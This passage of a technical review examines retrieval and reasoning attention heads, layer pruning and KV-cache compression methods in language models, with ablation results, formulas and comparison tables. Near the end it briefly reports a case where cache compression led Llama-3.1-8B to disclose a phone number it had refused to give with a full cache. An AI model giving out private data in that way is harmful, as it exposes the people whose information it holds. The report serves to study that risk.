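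This difference is only weak evidence that a model takes longer to find what it needs without retrieval heads and loses track of its reasoning without reasoning-critical heads. In the same paper, DuoAttention also tended to produce overlong answers, even though it keeps the retrieval heads and compresses the others. Overlong answers therefore occur whether retrieval heads lose their cache or keep it.

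RLKV's test supports only the broadest of the three meanings. A KV head's gate stays high if the model needs that head's access to distant text to reach the right answer. A head that fetches the 36 in the pencil problem would qualify, and so would one that helps the model keep track of which case it is working on. Reasoning-critical heads are therefore best understood as the heads needed for long answers, which may include many retrieval heads.

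### Single heads in the last layer of Qwen3-8B

In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed heads one at a time from layer 35 of Qwen3-8B and tested the model on GSM8K with one worked example in the prompt. Most removals made little difference, but removing any one of certain heads lowered accuracy by about 60 percentage points. Removing heads that share keys and values caused similar losses. Song and colleagues conclude that a few reasoning heads dominate the final stage of multi-step reasoning.

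Layer 35 is the last of the model's 36 layers, so a head there can do very little reasoning. Its output passes through one more feed-forward block before the model computes the next token's logits, and no later layer can build on it. Later tokens can't attend to it either, because the model computes layer 35's keys and values from the residual stream before the head adds its output. The head can affect the rest of the solution only through the next token the model writes.

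It could still be important for reasoning, for example by fetching a number just as the model needs to write it. But the size of the loss suggests a more general effect. If several heads each carried a separate part of the model's ability, two losses of 0.6 would add up to more than the whole score. Each removal must therefore break something that most answers depend on, which might be a step found in every solution or the ability to write coherent text and stop in the right place.

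GSM8K accuracy can't distinguish between these explanations. A better test would remove the same heads while the model writes something that needs no reasoning. The closest evidence in the paper is from MMLU, where removing deep layers hurt performance much more when the model had to generate its answer than when the test only compared the probabilities of the options. Song and colleagues take this as a sign that reasoning needs the deep layers. But the questions were the same in both cases, so damage to the output would explain the difference at least as well.

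Their results for a distilled version of Llama-3.1-8B show much smaller drops. The worst single removal lowered accuracy by about 0.03 in layer 12, 0.015 in layer 18 and 0.008 in layer 30, and removing some heads in layer 18 slightly improved it. On the full GSM8K test set of 1,319 questions, a drop of 0.008 would be about ten questions. These results show that indispensable single heads are not typical of the layers below the last one, but because Llama's last layer isn't among those reported, they don't show whether its final heads are as fragile as Qwen's.

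### Heads that emerge in reasoning training

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, argue that training for reasoning creates new heads, which a list made for the original model could miss. They used gradients to estimate how much each connection inside a model contributes to its output, kept the strongest connections as a circuit, and compared the heads in the circuit before and after training. They call a head emergent if it appears in the circuit only after training.

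The circuit of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B contained 56 heads. Distillation from DeepSeek-R1 added 32, and ordinary fine-tuning on written solutions added 34, most of which remained until the end of training. Reinforcement learning added only 19 or 20, and heads entered and left the circuit as the reward rose and fell.

Disabling these heads had mixed effects. In the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model, disabling between five and ten emergent heads lowered the score on AIME 2024 from 30.0 to 26.6, a difference of one problem, and on AIME 2025 from 26.6 to 16.6. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the same kind of ablation raised the AIME 2024 score from 40.0 to 53.3 but lowered the score on the easier AMC competition from 81.9 to 78.3. Disabling heads from a circuit for trivia questions lowered the smaller model's score to zero on every test, so disabling a few heads can evidently break that model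 in ways that have little to do with reasoning.

Park and colleagues also tried a gentler test, replacing each head's output with its average instead of zeroing it. The AMC score fell from about 60 to about 50 whether they did this to emergent heads or to heads from the original circuit, so this test gave no evidence that the emergent heads mattered more.

The heads added by fine-tuning may also not be new, as the word "emergent" implies. Zeroing about ten of them drove scores on AIME 2024, AMC and MATH almost to zero, but the intact scores given for comparison are those of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B before fine-tuning. If that was the model tested, it already depended heavily on these heads. The choice of prompts could explain why they appeared in the circuit only after fine-tuning. Park and colleagues built the circuits by contrasting typical openings from the two kinds of model, such as "Okay,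 so I have this problem" and "To determine the molecular". A head could enter the circuit because it helps produce the new style of opening, not because it has learned to reason.

The evidence for entirely new heads is therefore weak, but training may well change how a model uses the heads it has. Bogdan and colleagues found that receiver heads in their reasoning model focused more narrowly on particular sentences than receiver heads in the corresponding base model did. Park and colleagues compared Qwen3-8B with its chain of thought switched on and off. They found no heads exclusive to the reasoning mode, and the model used more heads with reasoning off.

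Retrieval heads seem to change little with reasoning training. *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) compares two 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, one specialised for programming and one for reasoning, and reports largely the same distribution of retrieval heads in both. An engineer could probably reuse a list of retrieval heads after reasoning training, but RLKV's advantage over DuoAttention suggests that in some models those heads are not enough for long answers.

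## Whether the heads lie in the middle layers, and what removing other layers does

Researchers often place retrieval and reasoning heads in a model's middle layers, which matches the published positions of some kinds of head but not others. If all the heads were there, engineers could keep the middle layers unchanged and remove or replace whole layers on either side, which is much simpler than treating each head separately. But experiments that delete whole layers suggest that long reasoning needs most of a model's layers.

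### Where the heads sit

Tran, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking*, give the positions of three kinds of head in the same two models: copying heads, QRHeads and contrastive retrieval heads (CoRe heads). CoRe heads are good at telling a relevant passage from similar irrelevant ones. The table shows the top eight of each kind, along with results from other studies. Layer numbers start at zero, and relative depth runs from 0% for the first layer to 100% for the last.

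| Model | What the test picked out | Layers | Relative depth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-1 7B | Heads for key-value lookup | 8 and 10 | 26% and 32% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Copying heads | 5 to 27 | 16% to 87% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | QRHeads | 13 to 20 | 42% to 65% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | CoRe heads | 8 to 14 | 26% to 45% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Gather head and aggregate head | 16 and 17 | 52% and 55% |
| Mistral 7B | Copying heads | 12 to 30 | 39% to 97% |
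| Mistral 7B | QRHeads | 15 to 20 | 48% to 65% |
| Mistral 7B | CoRe heads | 9 to 18 | 29% to 58% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Heads for a logic problem | 19 to 30 | 46% to 73% |
| Qwen3-8B | Layers that GSM8K needs most | 6, 23 and 35 | 17%, 66% and 100% |

The width of a range matters more here than its centre. Eight heads scattered at random over 32 layers would also have an average position near the middle, and the lowest and highest would typically be about 25 layers apart. Llama's copying heads are 22 layers apart, so they are hardly concentrated at all, although three of them share layer 16. Its CoRe heads are only six layers apart. (Four of Mistral's eight copying heads sit side by side in layer 18, where they share a single KV head.)

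The tests probably give different results because they measure different stages of the model's computation. QRHeads and CoRe heads match a question with a passage, which has to happen before the model can use the passage. A copying head only has to attend to the right token as the model writes it, and even a head in one of the last layers can raise that token's logit.

For the LLaMA-1 result, Song and colleagues removed heads only in layers 8 and 10, because deleting either layer had hurt key-value lookup. Removing the most important head in layer 8 lowered performance by about five percentage points, and the effects in layer 10 were smaller. This shows that some useful heads lie about a third of the way up the model, but the experiment didn't cover heads in other layers. Bick and colleagues' conversion method ranks heads individually and keeps the best ones, whatever layer they are in.

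### Ranking passages with half a model

Tran and colleagues looked for heads to use in reranking, or putting a search engine's results in a better order. As with QRHeads, the order depends on how much attention each passage gets from the question's tokens, so the model doesn't have to generate any text.

QRscore measures only the attention on the relevant passage, so a head that attends to everything roughly on topic can do well. The CoRe score compares the relevant passage $d^+$ with the irrelevant passages $d^-_i$:

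$$S(h) = \frac{\exp(s_h(d^+)/\tau)}{\exp(s_h(d^+)/\tau) + \sum_i \exp(s_h(d^-_i)/\tau)}$$

Here $s_h(d)$ is the share of attention that passage $d$ receives through head $h$, averaged over the question's tokens, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly differences in this share affect the CoRe score. Suppose one head puts 30% of its attention on the right passage and 40% on a near-duplicate, while another puts 10% on the right passage and 1% on the near-duplicate. QRscore ranks the first head higher. With only these two passages and a temperature of 0.1, the CoRe scores are 0.27 and 0.71, so CoRe ranks the second head higher.

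Tran and colleagues averaged this score over 1,000 search questions, each with one correct passage and 49 similar but wrong ones, and kept the eight heads that scored highest. On BEIR, a collection of search tasks, Llama-3.1-8B scored 52.1 for ranking quality with CoRe heads, 51.3 with QRHeads and 50.2 with all its heads. The advantage was largest where wrong passages closely resembled the right one. In finding duplicate questions, Qwen3-4B scored 81.2 with CoRe heads and 61.0 with QRHeads.

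Tran and colleagues then deleted the last half of the layers. Ranking quality hardly changed in Llama or Mistral, memory use fell by about 40%, and each ranking took about 20% less time. They conclude that the computation relevant to reranking is concentrated in the middle of the model.

For Llama, though, the result follows from the order in which a transformer computes its layers. A head in layer 14 calculates its attention from the residual stream that enters layer 14, so nothing in a higher layer can affect it. None of Llama's CoRe heads is above layer 14, so deleting all 17 layers above it would leave the ranking exactly the same.

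Mistral is more informative because halving it removes two of its eight CoRe heads, in layers 16 and 18, and the remaining six were evidently enough. The other lists lose more heads. Halving Llama removes three of its QRHeads and five of its copying heads, and halving Mistral removes seven QRHeads and six copying heads. This fits the finding that rerankers built on those heads worked well only until 30% to 40% of the layers were removed.

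A model that writes text can't stop at a middle layer, because it computes the next token's logits from the residual stream after the last layer. Bick and colleagues' pruned Llama, for example, could still choose a letter on MMLU but was poor at judging whole answers. Several copying heads are also in layers that a reranker can discard. The position of CoRe heads therefore shows where a model locates a passage, but not how many more layers it needs to use that passage.

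### A proposed middle stage for combining information

The heads that Gemma-2-9B used to solve the logic problem were between 46% and 73% of the way up the model's layers. In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) propose more generally that models have a middle stage in which they turn information about particular words into abstract relations.

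They ran models on ten GSM8K problems and recorded the length of each head's output vector at every generated token. For every pair of heads (about 663,000 pairs in Qwen3-8B-Base), they measured how well the two lengths at one token predict the two lengths at the next. Some of this predictive information is redundant (either head alone would provide it). Some is synergistic (it takes both heads), just as you have to see both of two tossed coins to know whether they match.

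A head's composition score is the average amount of information that is synergistic at one token and stays synergistic at the next. Its preservation score is the same average for information that stays redundant. In Qwen3-8B-Base, heads with relatively high composition scores cluster in the middle layers, and heads with relatively high preservation scores are more common towards the first and last layers.

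A second experiment used word patterns such as ABBA, which "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil" both follow despite having no words in common. Zhang, Shen and colleagues trained a simple classifier on one set of words to recognise six such patterns from what a layer adds to the residual stream, then tested it on the other set. It worked best on the middle layers, where a similar classifier had more trouble identifying the last visible word. This is the more convincing part of the study, because a classifier that had learned particular words would fail on the new ones.

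The study also tested whether later layers depend on the middle ones. If a later layer normally adds $\Delta$ to the residual stream, and adds $\tilde{\Delta}$ after an intervention on an earlier layer, the disturbance is

$$D = \frac{\lVert \Delta - \tilde{\Delta} \rVert}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

A value of 0.5 means that the later layer's contribution changed by half its own length. There were four interventions:

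1. Skip the earlier layer throughout.
2. Skip it only while the model reads the prompt.
3. Subtract what it wrote from the input of one later layer.
4. Do the same subtraction, but measure the change only at later generated positions.

All four tended to cause the largest disturbances when the earlier layer was in the middle. The second is the most interesting for retrieval because it suggests that what middle layers output while processing a prompt still influences the model many tokens later. But $D$ measures how much a later layer's contribution changes, and a large change doesn't necessarily make the answer wrong.

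Zhang, Shen and colleagues removed heads from an instruction-tuned Gemma-3-12B and measured its accuracy on GSM8K. Accuracy fell fastest when they removed composition-oriented heads first, more slowly when they removed random heads, and slowest when they removed preservation-oriented heads first. But composition-oriented heads are mostly in the interior layers, so accuracy may have fallen fastest because those layers matter for some other reason. Removing random heads from the same layers would have separated the two explanations.

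The score is also an indirect measure of combining information, because it doesn't account for the content of a head's output. A head that fetches a different number at every step could still produce output vectors of nearly constant length.

The location varied across the five models. In Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B, the composition-oriented region lies in the early to middle layers, and it is broader in the larger model. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two kinds of head alternate through the intermediate layers, and in Gemma-3-12B the region is wide and noisy. Zhang, Shen and colleagues count these as the same pattern because composition is always strongest away from the outermost layers. That claim is much weaker than saying composition happens in the middle layers, and it wouldn't tell an engineer which layers to keep.

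### How deep layers came to look dispensable

A transformer layer is easy to delete, because it only adds something to the residual stream. If one skips it, the next layer simply receives the stream as it was. In 2024, several groups found that language models tolerate this surprisingly well. One of their methods, ShortGPT, ranks layers by a measure called Block Influence:

$$\text{BI}_l = 1 - \text{average of } \cos(h_l, h_{l+1})$$

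where $h_l$ is the vector that enters layer $l$ and $h_{l+1}$ the vector that leaves it. Layers that hardly change the vector's direction score near zero, and ShortGPT deletes those first. According to Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, it preserved up to 85% of a model's accuracy after deleting 20% to 30% of the layers, and later work recovered over 90% with fine-tuning. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first layers to go are 24 to 28, so it was natural to conclude that deep layers do little.

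However, a small change of direction can still be important. The residual stream tends to get longer as layers add to it. If a layer adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to a stream of length 2, its Block Influence is 0.11. If the stream has length 10, the same addition has a Block Influence of 0.005, but the added vector might contain the digit that the model is about to write.

The ranking can also depend heavily on the text sample used to compute it. Wang and colleagues found that ShortGPT first deletes layers 20, 17 and 21 of Qwen3-8B when the sample is books, but layers 2, 3 and 1 when it is competition mathematics. The layers ranked least important using books are 49% to 60% of the way up the model, very close to where the composition study finds its most important heads. For Llama-3.1-8B, the sample made little difference.

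Most of the reassuring results also came from tests in which the model doesn't write anything.

### Scored options and written answers

Song and colleagues removed each layer in turn from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and tested the resulting models on MMLU. When the test just compared the probabilities of the answer options, only the earliest layers seemed to matter much. When the models wrote their answers, removing middle or deep layers also lowered scores substantially.

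A test that compares probabilities is easier to pass because the right option only has to be more probable than the other options. If damage to a model lowers the probability of the right letter from 60% to 2%, and each of the three wrong letters gets 1%, the test still counts the answer as correct. But a model that has to write its answer would probably begin with something else, since 95% of the probability is on other tokens.

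Song and colleagues also compared a retrieval task with a reasoning task. The losses below are in percentage points.

| Model | Task | Scoring | Layers whose removal did most harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Key-value lookup | Probabilities | The first few, up to 80 points |
| LLaMA-1 7B | Key-value lookup | Probabilities | The first two, up to 60 points, with smaller losses in some middle layers |
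| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | Written answers | Early and middle layers, 60 points or more |
| Qwen3-8B | GSM8K | Written answers | Layers 6, 23 and 35, over 50 points at worst |

They conclude that retrieval is concentrated in shallow layers and that reasoning relies heavily on deeper ones. The experiments can't establish this because the task and the scoring method change together. The MMLU results show that changing the scoring alone can make deep layers look important. Separating the effects of task and scoring would require testing key-value lookup with written answers, or a reasoning task scored by probabilities.

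Removing the first few layers also lowered accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, by up to 30 points. These layers probably do something that every task needs, so removing them would hurt retrieval wherever the retrieval heads were.

Bick and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. Llama-3.1-8B scored clearly lower on their dictionary test when they removed just the aggregate head in layer 17. Song and colleagues used the same kind of task and found almost no loss from removing any whole layer above the lowest ones. The difference could be because Song and colleagues used an easier version of the task or more forgiving scoring, but in either case their test was not sensitive enough to rule out retrieval in the middle layers.

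The evidence that reasoning depends on deep layers comes mainly from Qwen3-8B. One of that model's three critical layers is the last, whose heads can do little reasoning. In Llama-3.1-8B, performance on GSM8K depended more on early and middle layers.

### Long reasoning after losing one or two layers

Wang and colleagues tested two models that write long chains of thought, Qwen3-8B and s1.1-7B (Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned for reasoning). As ShortGPT deleted more of Qwen3-8B's layers, the model's MMLU score declined slowly, but its score on the AIME24 competition problems was close to zero by the time a tenth of the layers were gone.

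Reasoning models normally solve more problems when they are given more thinking tokens. Averaged over three pruning methods, Qwen3-8B with one layer missing solved 35% of AIME24 problems with a budget of 512 thinking tokens and 45% with 8,192. With two layers missing, it solved 8% and 15%, so a budget sixteen times as large did not come close to making up for the loss of a second layer.

Pruned models often got stuck repeating themselves. Wang and colleagues counted an answer as looping if some sequence of 30 tokens occurred at least ten times. The intact Qwen3-8B looped in 10% of its answers, compared with 40% after ShortGPT deleted one layer and 100% after it deleted two. Fine-tuning on reasoning examples almost eliminated the loops, but even 10,000 examples did not restore the original performance, so repetition explains at most part of the lost performance.

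Their results give some support to the idea that middle layers matter more. After light fine-tuning, at the best of five learning rates, Qwen3-8B solved 17 of the 30 AIME24 problems without layers 33 and 34, but only 6 without layers 17 and 20. All these runs kept the last layer, because deleting it causes a sharp drop in performance. But when Wang and colleagues deleted each layer in turn, they found that almost all of them contribute to long reasoning, which they describe as widely distributed across the model. This suggests that deleting every layer outside a middle band would probably harm long reasoning.

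In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) tested how much lost performance fine-tuning can restore after layers are removed. They deleted a quarter of the layers from several models and fine-tuned each pruned model on answers written by its intact version. Llama-3.1-8B regained about 90% of its original performance on tests that compare probabilities, but only 63% on tasks with written answers. Even fine-tuning on GSM8K's own training problems did not restore the original scores on that benchmark. Llama scored 79.3% before pruning, 0.9% after it and at most 51.5% after fine-tuning. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 89.4%, 2.1% and 65.2%.

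Longer answers give a damaged model more chances to go wrong, but that can't be the whole explanation. Shrestha and colleagues also gave Qwen2.5-7B sums such as (7 + 5) − 6, which required it to predict only one digit. Its accuracy fell from 96% to 37% after pruning and recovered to 74% with fine-tuning. So even a one-digit answer can reveal the damage if the question requires some computation.

Shrestha and colleagues also sorted 100 wrong GSM8K answers from the intact Qwen2.5-7B and 100 from the pruned and fine-tuned version. Logic errors were about as common in both samples (67 and 66), while pure calculation errors rose from 14 to 23, which they take to mean that a larger share of failures now comes from calculation. But the pruned model fails on roughly 71% of problems, compared with 11% for the intact model, and most of the additional failures are errors of logic. Applied to the whole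 test, the samples imply that logic errors rose from about 7% of all problems to 47%, and pure calculation errors from about 1.5% to 16%.

Writing seems to depend particularly on the last few layers. After the same fine-tuning, Llama kept 86% of its original score for summarising news articles when Block Influence chose which eight layers to delete, but only 18% when the last eight were deleted. In Wang and colleagues' ranking of Llama-3.1-8B's layers, computed on books, the first eight that Block Influence removes are layers 22 to 29. If the ranking was similar here, both methods deleted mostly deep layers and differed mainly in whether they kept the final two.

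These experiments don't isolate attention heads, because deleting a layer also deletes its feed-forward block. That block holds about four-fifths of the layer's weights in Llama-3.1-8B, and the lost arithmetic ability could well have depended on it. Replacing only the attention in a layer may do less harm. Deleting layers also sped up generation only modestly. Removing a quarter of the layers made it about 1.3 times as fast, and removing two layers made it 1.1 to 1.15 times as fast while preserving about 85% to 90% of performance.

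### Why harmless deletions don't add up

Studies that remove one layer at a time often find several that a model barely misses. It is tempting to delete them all, but the combined loss from two layers $i$ and $j$ has a third component:

$$L(i, j) = L(i) + L(j) + I(i, j)$$

Deleting one layer at a time measures $L(i)$ and $L(j)$ but not the interaction $I(i, j)$. If either layer alone can perform a step that the model needs, $L(i)$ and $L(j)$ are both zero, and the entire loss from deleting both layers is in the interaction. The backup heads in GPT-2 small present the same problem.

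Layers can interact even if they do unrelated work, because deleting one changes the input to every layer above it. A model may still work when its inputs are slightly unusual after one deletion, but several deletions together can produce vectors unlike any that occurred in training. Deleting two layers can also do less damage than the sum of deleting each alone. If the layers perform successive steps of one process, deleting the second does no further damage once the first is gone.

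How much a layer matters therefore depends on which other layers are present. Similarly, Llama's gather and aggregate heads became indispensable only after Bick and colleagues pruned the rest of the model.

Shrestha and colleagues accordingly call single-layer deletions "diagnostic rather than predictive". They also tried a greedy procedure, which deletes the layer whose removal does the least harm, retests the remaining layers, and repeats. Choosing eight of 32 layers this way takes 228 tests, compared with about 10.5 million to test every possible set of eight. The procedure accounts for earlier deletions but can't reverse one that turns out badly. It worked better than simpler rankings for Qwen2.5-7B but didn't consistently help for Llama or Mistral. A conversion that replaces the attention in most layers makes even more changes at once, so its effect on reasoning has to be measured in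 the finished model.

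## Keeping a full cache only for selected heads

Deleting a layer or replacing its attention changes the input to every layer above it. Compressing the cache is much less disruptive because the model keeps all its weights and every head still computes queries, keys and values. Selected heads keep the keys and values of the whole text, while the others keep only those of the attention sinks and the most recent tokens. RLKV works this way, but most such methods select heads for retrieval, without testing long answers.

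### How much of the cache remains

Suppose a model has $n$ KV heads and the text has $L$ tokens, so the full cache holds $nL$ pairs of keys and values. If a share $f$ of the KV heads keeps everything and each of the others keeps $W$ tokens, sinks included, the remaining fraction is

$$\frac{f n L + (1-f)\, n W}{nL} = f + (1-f)\frac{W}{L}$$

for any text of at least $W$ tokens.

If 64 of Llama-3.1-8B's 256 KV heads keep a full cache for a 131,072-token text and the others keep 1,152 tokens each, $f$ is 0.25 and $W/L$ is 0.0088. This leaves 25.7% of the cache, or 4.1 GiB of the original 16 GiB. For a 4,096-token text, the same settings would leave 46%.

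On long texts, the full-cache heads use nearly all the remaining memory, so the savings depend mostly on how many heads need a full cache. In this example, shortening the window of the other 192 heads from 1,152 to 320 tokens would save 78 MiB, while compressing one more head would save 63 MiB.

Under grouped-query attention, the selected heads have to be KV heads, because the query heads in a group share one cache and the model must keep all of it if any of them depends on distant text. *RazorAttention* (Tang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) therefore keeps a group's full cache if any of its query heads qualifies.

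Their method selects 15% of query heads. In a model with four query heads per group, the selected heads could use from 15% of the KV heads, if they fill whole groups, to 60%, if no two share a group. If they were scattered at random, they would use 48%.

Selecting tokens separately for each query head can even make the cache larger. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cache Me If You Can* that two popular methods, SnapKV and PyramidKV, copy the shared keys and values for every query head before dropping any. When they instead selected tokens jointly for each group of query heads that shares keys and values in Llama-3.1-8B, PyramidKV's peak memory on recall tasks fell from 43.8 to 33.7 GiB.

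### Choosing the heads

RazorAttention, by Tang and colleagues, identifies induction heads using random tokens repeated four times. It keeps a full cache for the 14% of heads with the strongest induction pattern and for the 1% that attend most to an earlier occurrence of the current token, called echo heads. The other heads keep four attention-sink tokens plus either the latest 4,000 tokens or the latest fifth of the text, whichever is longer.

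With $f = 0.15$ and $W/L = 0.2$, the formula gives 0.32, which matches the compression ratio of 3.125 that Tang and colleagues report. But the window is never shorter than 4,000 tokens, so it takes up more than a fifth of any text under 20,000 tokens. Much of their evidence comes from LongBench, a collection of long-text tasks, and six of its question-answering sets average 8,683 tokens. At that length, the method keeps about 54% of the cache.

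For each compressed head, RazorAttention also stores a compensation token, whose key and value are the averages of the dropped tokens' keys and values. The softmax weights this token by the number of tokens dropped. This works reasonably well for a head that spreads its attention evenly, but it can't replace a precise match. If one of 1,000 dropped tokens has an attention score of 10 and the rest have 0, their exponentials add up to about 23,000, while the compensation token contributes about 1,010.

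A control experiment shows that the choice of heads matters. On one set of document questions, Qwen1.5-7B scored 46.9 with its full cache and 40.8 when every head kept only the latest 4,000 tokens. Restoring the full cache for the selected heads raised the score to 45.5, while doing so for random heads gave 40.7. On the needle test, the model scored 69.5 when 6% of heads kept a full cache, 86.6 when 15% did, and 87.1 when all did, so heads ranked below the top 6% also contribute.

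*DuoAttention* (Xiao, Tang and colleagues, 2024) selects retrieval heads, which it defines as those that "significantly alter model outputs when restricted to recent tokens and attention sinks". This is broader than the copying definition because it can also include heads that use distant text for something other than copying.

DuoAttention gives each KV head a gate $\alpha$ that mixes full and local attention, the design that RLKV later adopted. The model reads a long text containing ten random 32-word passkeys and has to repeat them at the end. Training leaves the model's weights fixed and adjusts only the gates to minimise

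$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j} \left\lVert H^{(i)}_{\text{full}}[j] - H^{(i)}_{\text{mixed}}[j] \right\rVert^2 + 0.05 \sum_{h} |\alpha_h|$$

where $H[j]$ is the last layer's output at token $j$ of the repeated passkeys, and $N$ is the number of examples. The first term penalises any change in that output, and the second is an L1 penalty like RLKV's. After 2,000 steps, the heads with the highest gates keep a full cache. In the main tests, the others kept 64 sinks and 256 recent tokens.

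Xiao and colleagues needed a full cache for 25% of heads in a version of Llama-2-7B, which doesn't share KV heads, and for 50% in a version of Llama-3-8B, which does. Memory use fell by a factor of up to 2.55 in the Llama-2 model and 1.67 in the Llama-3 model. By the formula, the cache alone could shrink by factors of nearly 4 and 2, but the weights also take up memory. Generation was up to 2.18 times as fast in the Llama-2 model and 1.50 times as fast in the Llama-3 model.

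PruLong, the method that Bhaskar and colleagues propose, addresses a weakness in this training. A head with a gate of 0.4 still receives 40% of its full attention while the gates are being learned, but may receive none once the model is in use. PruLong instead switches each head fully on or off at random and learns the probability $\pi$ of keeping it on:

$$\max_{\lambda_1, \lambda_2}\ \min_{\pi}\ \ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \text{Bern}(\pi)}\big[\text{next-token loss}\big] + \lambda_1 (s - t) + \lambda_2 (s - t)^2$$

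Here $z$ is the random on-off pattern, $s$ is the expected share of compressed heads, and $t$ is the target share. Training adjusts the multipliers $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to raise the penalty whenever $s$ differs from $t$. The training texts are books, code and other natural documents.

With 70% of KV heads compressed in Llama-3.1-8B, PruLong scored 91.4 on recall tasks, compared with 95.2 for the full cache and 49.2 for DuoAttention. Training on natural text doesn't explain the gain alone, because DuoAttention's recall score fell to 38.6 when Bhaskar and colleagues trained it on the same documents. PruLong scored only 65.2 when trained on passkeys, so the best training data depends on the objective. Xiao and colleagues had also found that passkeys worked better for DuoAttention, reasoning that nearby words are enough to predict most tokens in natural text.

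### Adding reasoning to the score

Fu, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Heads Matter*, give each head its own budget of tokens instead of either a full cache or just a window. Their method, HeadKV-R2, sets the budgets with a needle test that requires a small inference. The inserted text contains a fact $r$ and two candidate answers, $c^1$ and $c^2$. For example, $r$ might give John's and Mary's ages, $c^1$ Mary's favourite thing, and $c^2$ John's. The question asks for the younger person's favourite thing, so the model has to use $r$ to work out that John is younger and choose $c^2$.

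If the correct answer has $N$ tokens, the score of head $h$ is

$$S_h = \sum_{t=1}^{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{a_{t,i}}{N}\, \mathbf{1}\big[\text{token}_{t,i} \in c^2\big]$$

where $a_{t,i}$ is the head's $i$-th largest attention weight at step $t$, and $\mathbf{1}$ is one if that weight falls on the correct answer and zero otherwise. Suppose the answer has four tokens, and at one step a head puts 50% of its attention on a sink and 20% and 10% on two answer tokens. The copying test gives it nothing for this step. The new score gives it 0.3 / 4 = 0.075, and many more heads end up with a score above zero.

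The score doesn't count attention to the ages, so a head that works out who is younger scores zero unless it also attends to the answer. The heads that determine where to look can differ from the one that attends to the answer, as in the logic problem in Gemma-2-9B. HeadKV-R2 therefore finds heads that locate the right answer when an inference is needed, which may not be the heads that make the inference.

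The method gives each head an initial budget of $b$ tokens, takes $b/\beta$ tokens from each budget to form a common pool, and divides the pool among the heads in proportion to their scores. With $b = 128$, $\beta = 2$ and 1,024 heads, the pool has 65,536 tokens. A head with 1% of the total score would keep 719 tokens, and one with a score of zero would keep 64. Within its budget, each head keeps the tokens that receive the most attention from the last eight tokens of the prompt, as in SnapKV.

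The table gives average scores on six sets of LongBench questions, with 128 tokens per head on average.

| Method | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full cache | 32.9 | 33.0 |
| SnapKV, equal budgets | 26.4 | 26.7 |
| Budgets from the copying score | 30.4 | 31.0 |
| New scoring rule, old needles | 31.0 | 31.0 |
| New scoring rule, reasoning needles | 32.0 | 31.4 |

Most of the improvement comes from giving heads unequal budgets. The reasoning needles add 1.0 point for Llama and 0.4 for Mistral, which modestly supports including reasoning in the selection. Fu and colleagues also tried eight values of $\beta$ and reported the best result, which gives their method a small advantage over SnapKV.

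The reported result for Llama is 97% of full performance with 1.5% of the cache, where 1.5% is 128 tokens divided by the average input length. If every query head stores its own selection, as in the original SnapKV, the method could use up to four times that share of a grouped cache. The figure also doesn't mean that 1.5% of heads are enough. The prompt ends with the question, so the method can discard whatever seems irrelevant to it.

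### Dropping tokens from all heads equally

The older alternative gives every head the same number of tokens. H2O keeps the tokens that have received the most attention so far, while StreamingLLM keeps attention sinks and recent tokens in every head. The table uses average LongBench scores to compare these methods with head selection. RazorAttention's averages cover fewer tasks than DuoAttention's, so scores can be compared only within a row.

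| Model and selection method | Full cache | Selected heads | H2O | StreamingLLM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen1.5-7B, RazorAttention | 36.0 | 35.9 | 34.2 | 17.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, RazorAttention | 35.4 | 34.9 | 32.9 | 9.9 |
| Llama-2-7B-32K, DuoAttention at 25% | 37.5 | 34.5 | 26.8 | 27.8 |
| Llama-3-8B-1048K, DuoAttention at 50% | 40.1 | 40.2 | 35.8 | 32.3 |

Head selection did better in every row, but it still lowered Llama-2's score by three points on average and by nine on a set of dialogue summaries.

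If every head drops a token from its cache, the model can't retrieve that token to answer a later question. Tang and colleagues added two off-topic sentences to a document of about 8,000 tokens and asked about each. With H2O, the model answered neither question correctly. With SnapKV, which used the first question to select the tokens to keep, it answered only the first. With RazorAttention, it answered both because the selected heads still had the whole document in their caches.

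*KVzip* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) drops tokens without knowing the questions in advance. After the model has read a text, KVzip has it process the text again after an instruction to repeat it. KVzip scores each stored key-value pair by the largest attention weight it receives from any query in its group during the repetition, then drops the pairs with the lowest scores. This shrinks the cache by a factor of three to four with little loss on most of the paper's tests, including some with several questions about one text. However, the scoring adds 2.1 to 2.2 times the time needed to read the text once, as measured in *EchoPress* (2026).

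KVzip can also rank whole heads by each head's highest token score. Kim and colleagues did this in less than a minute using one 88,000-token book excerpt, whereas DuoAttention needs several hours on eight graphics cards. Their ranking gave better average results on 12 benchmarks than DuoAttention's published ranking when they kept at least 40% of the cache. Much of DuoAttention's training may therefore be unnecessary for finding useful heads.

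Kim and colleagues also noticed that Llama-3.1-8B refused to give out a phone number from its context when it had the full cache, but gave the number when KVzip had reduced the cache to 40%. Accuracy scores would not reveal this change. This is only one example, but it shows that a model with a compressed cache can retain the information it needs and still lose a safety behaviour.

Bhaskar and colleagues compare head selection with token dropping in a more demanding way. They add up the cache entries in memory at every step of reading and writing, and call this sum, as a percentage of the total for full attention, the KV footprint. The table shows the smallest footprint at which Llama-3.1-8B kept 90% of its original score.

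| Task | DuoAttention | PruLong | PyramidKV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recall | 58 | 46 | 64 |
| Questions with retrieved passages | 49 | 37 | under 34 |
| Reranking passages | 69 | 61 | 94 |
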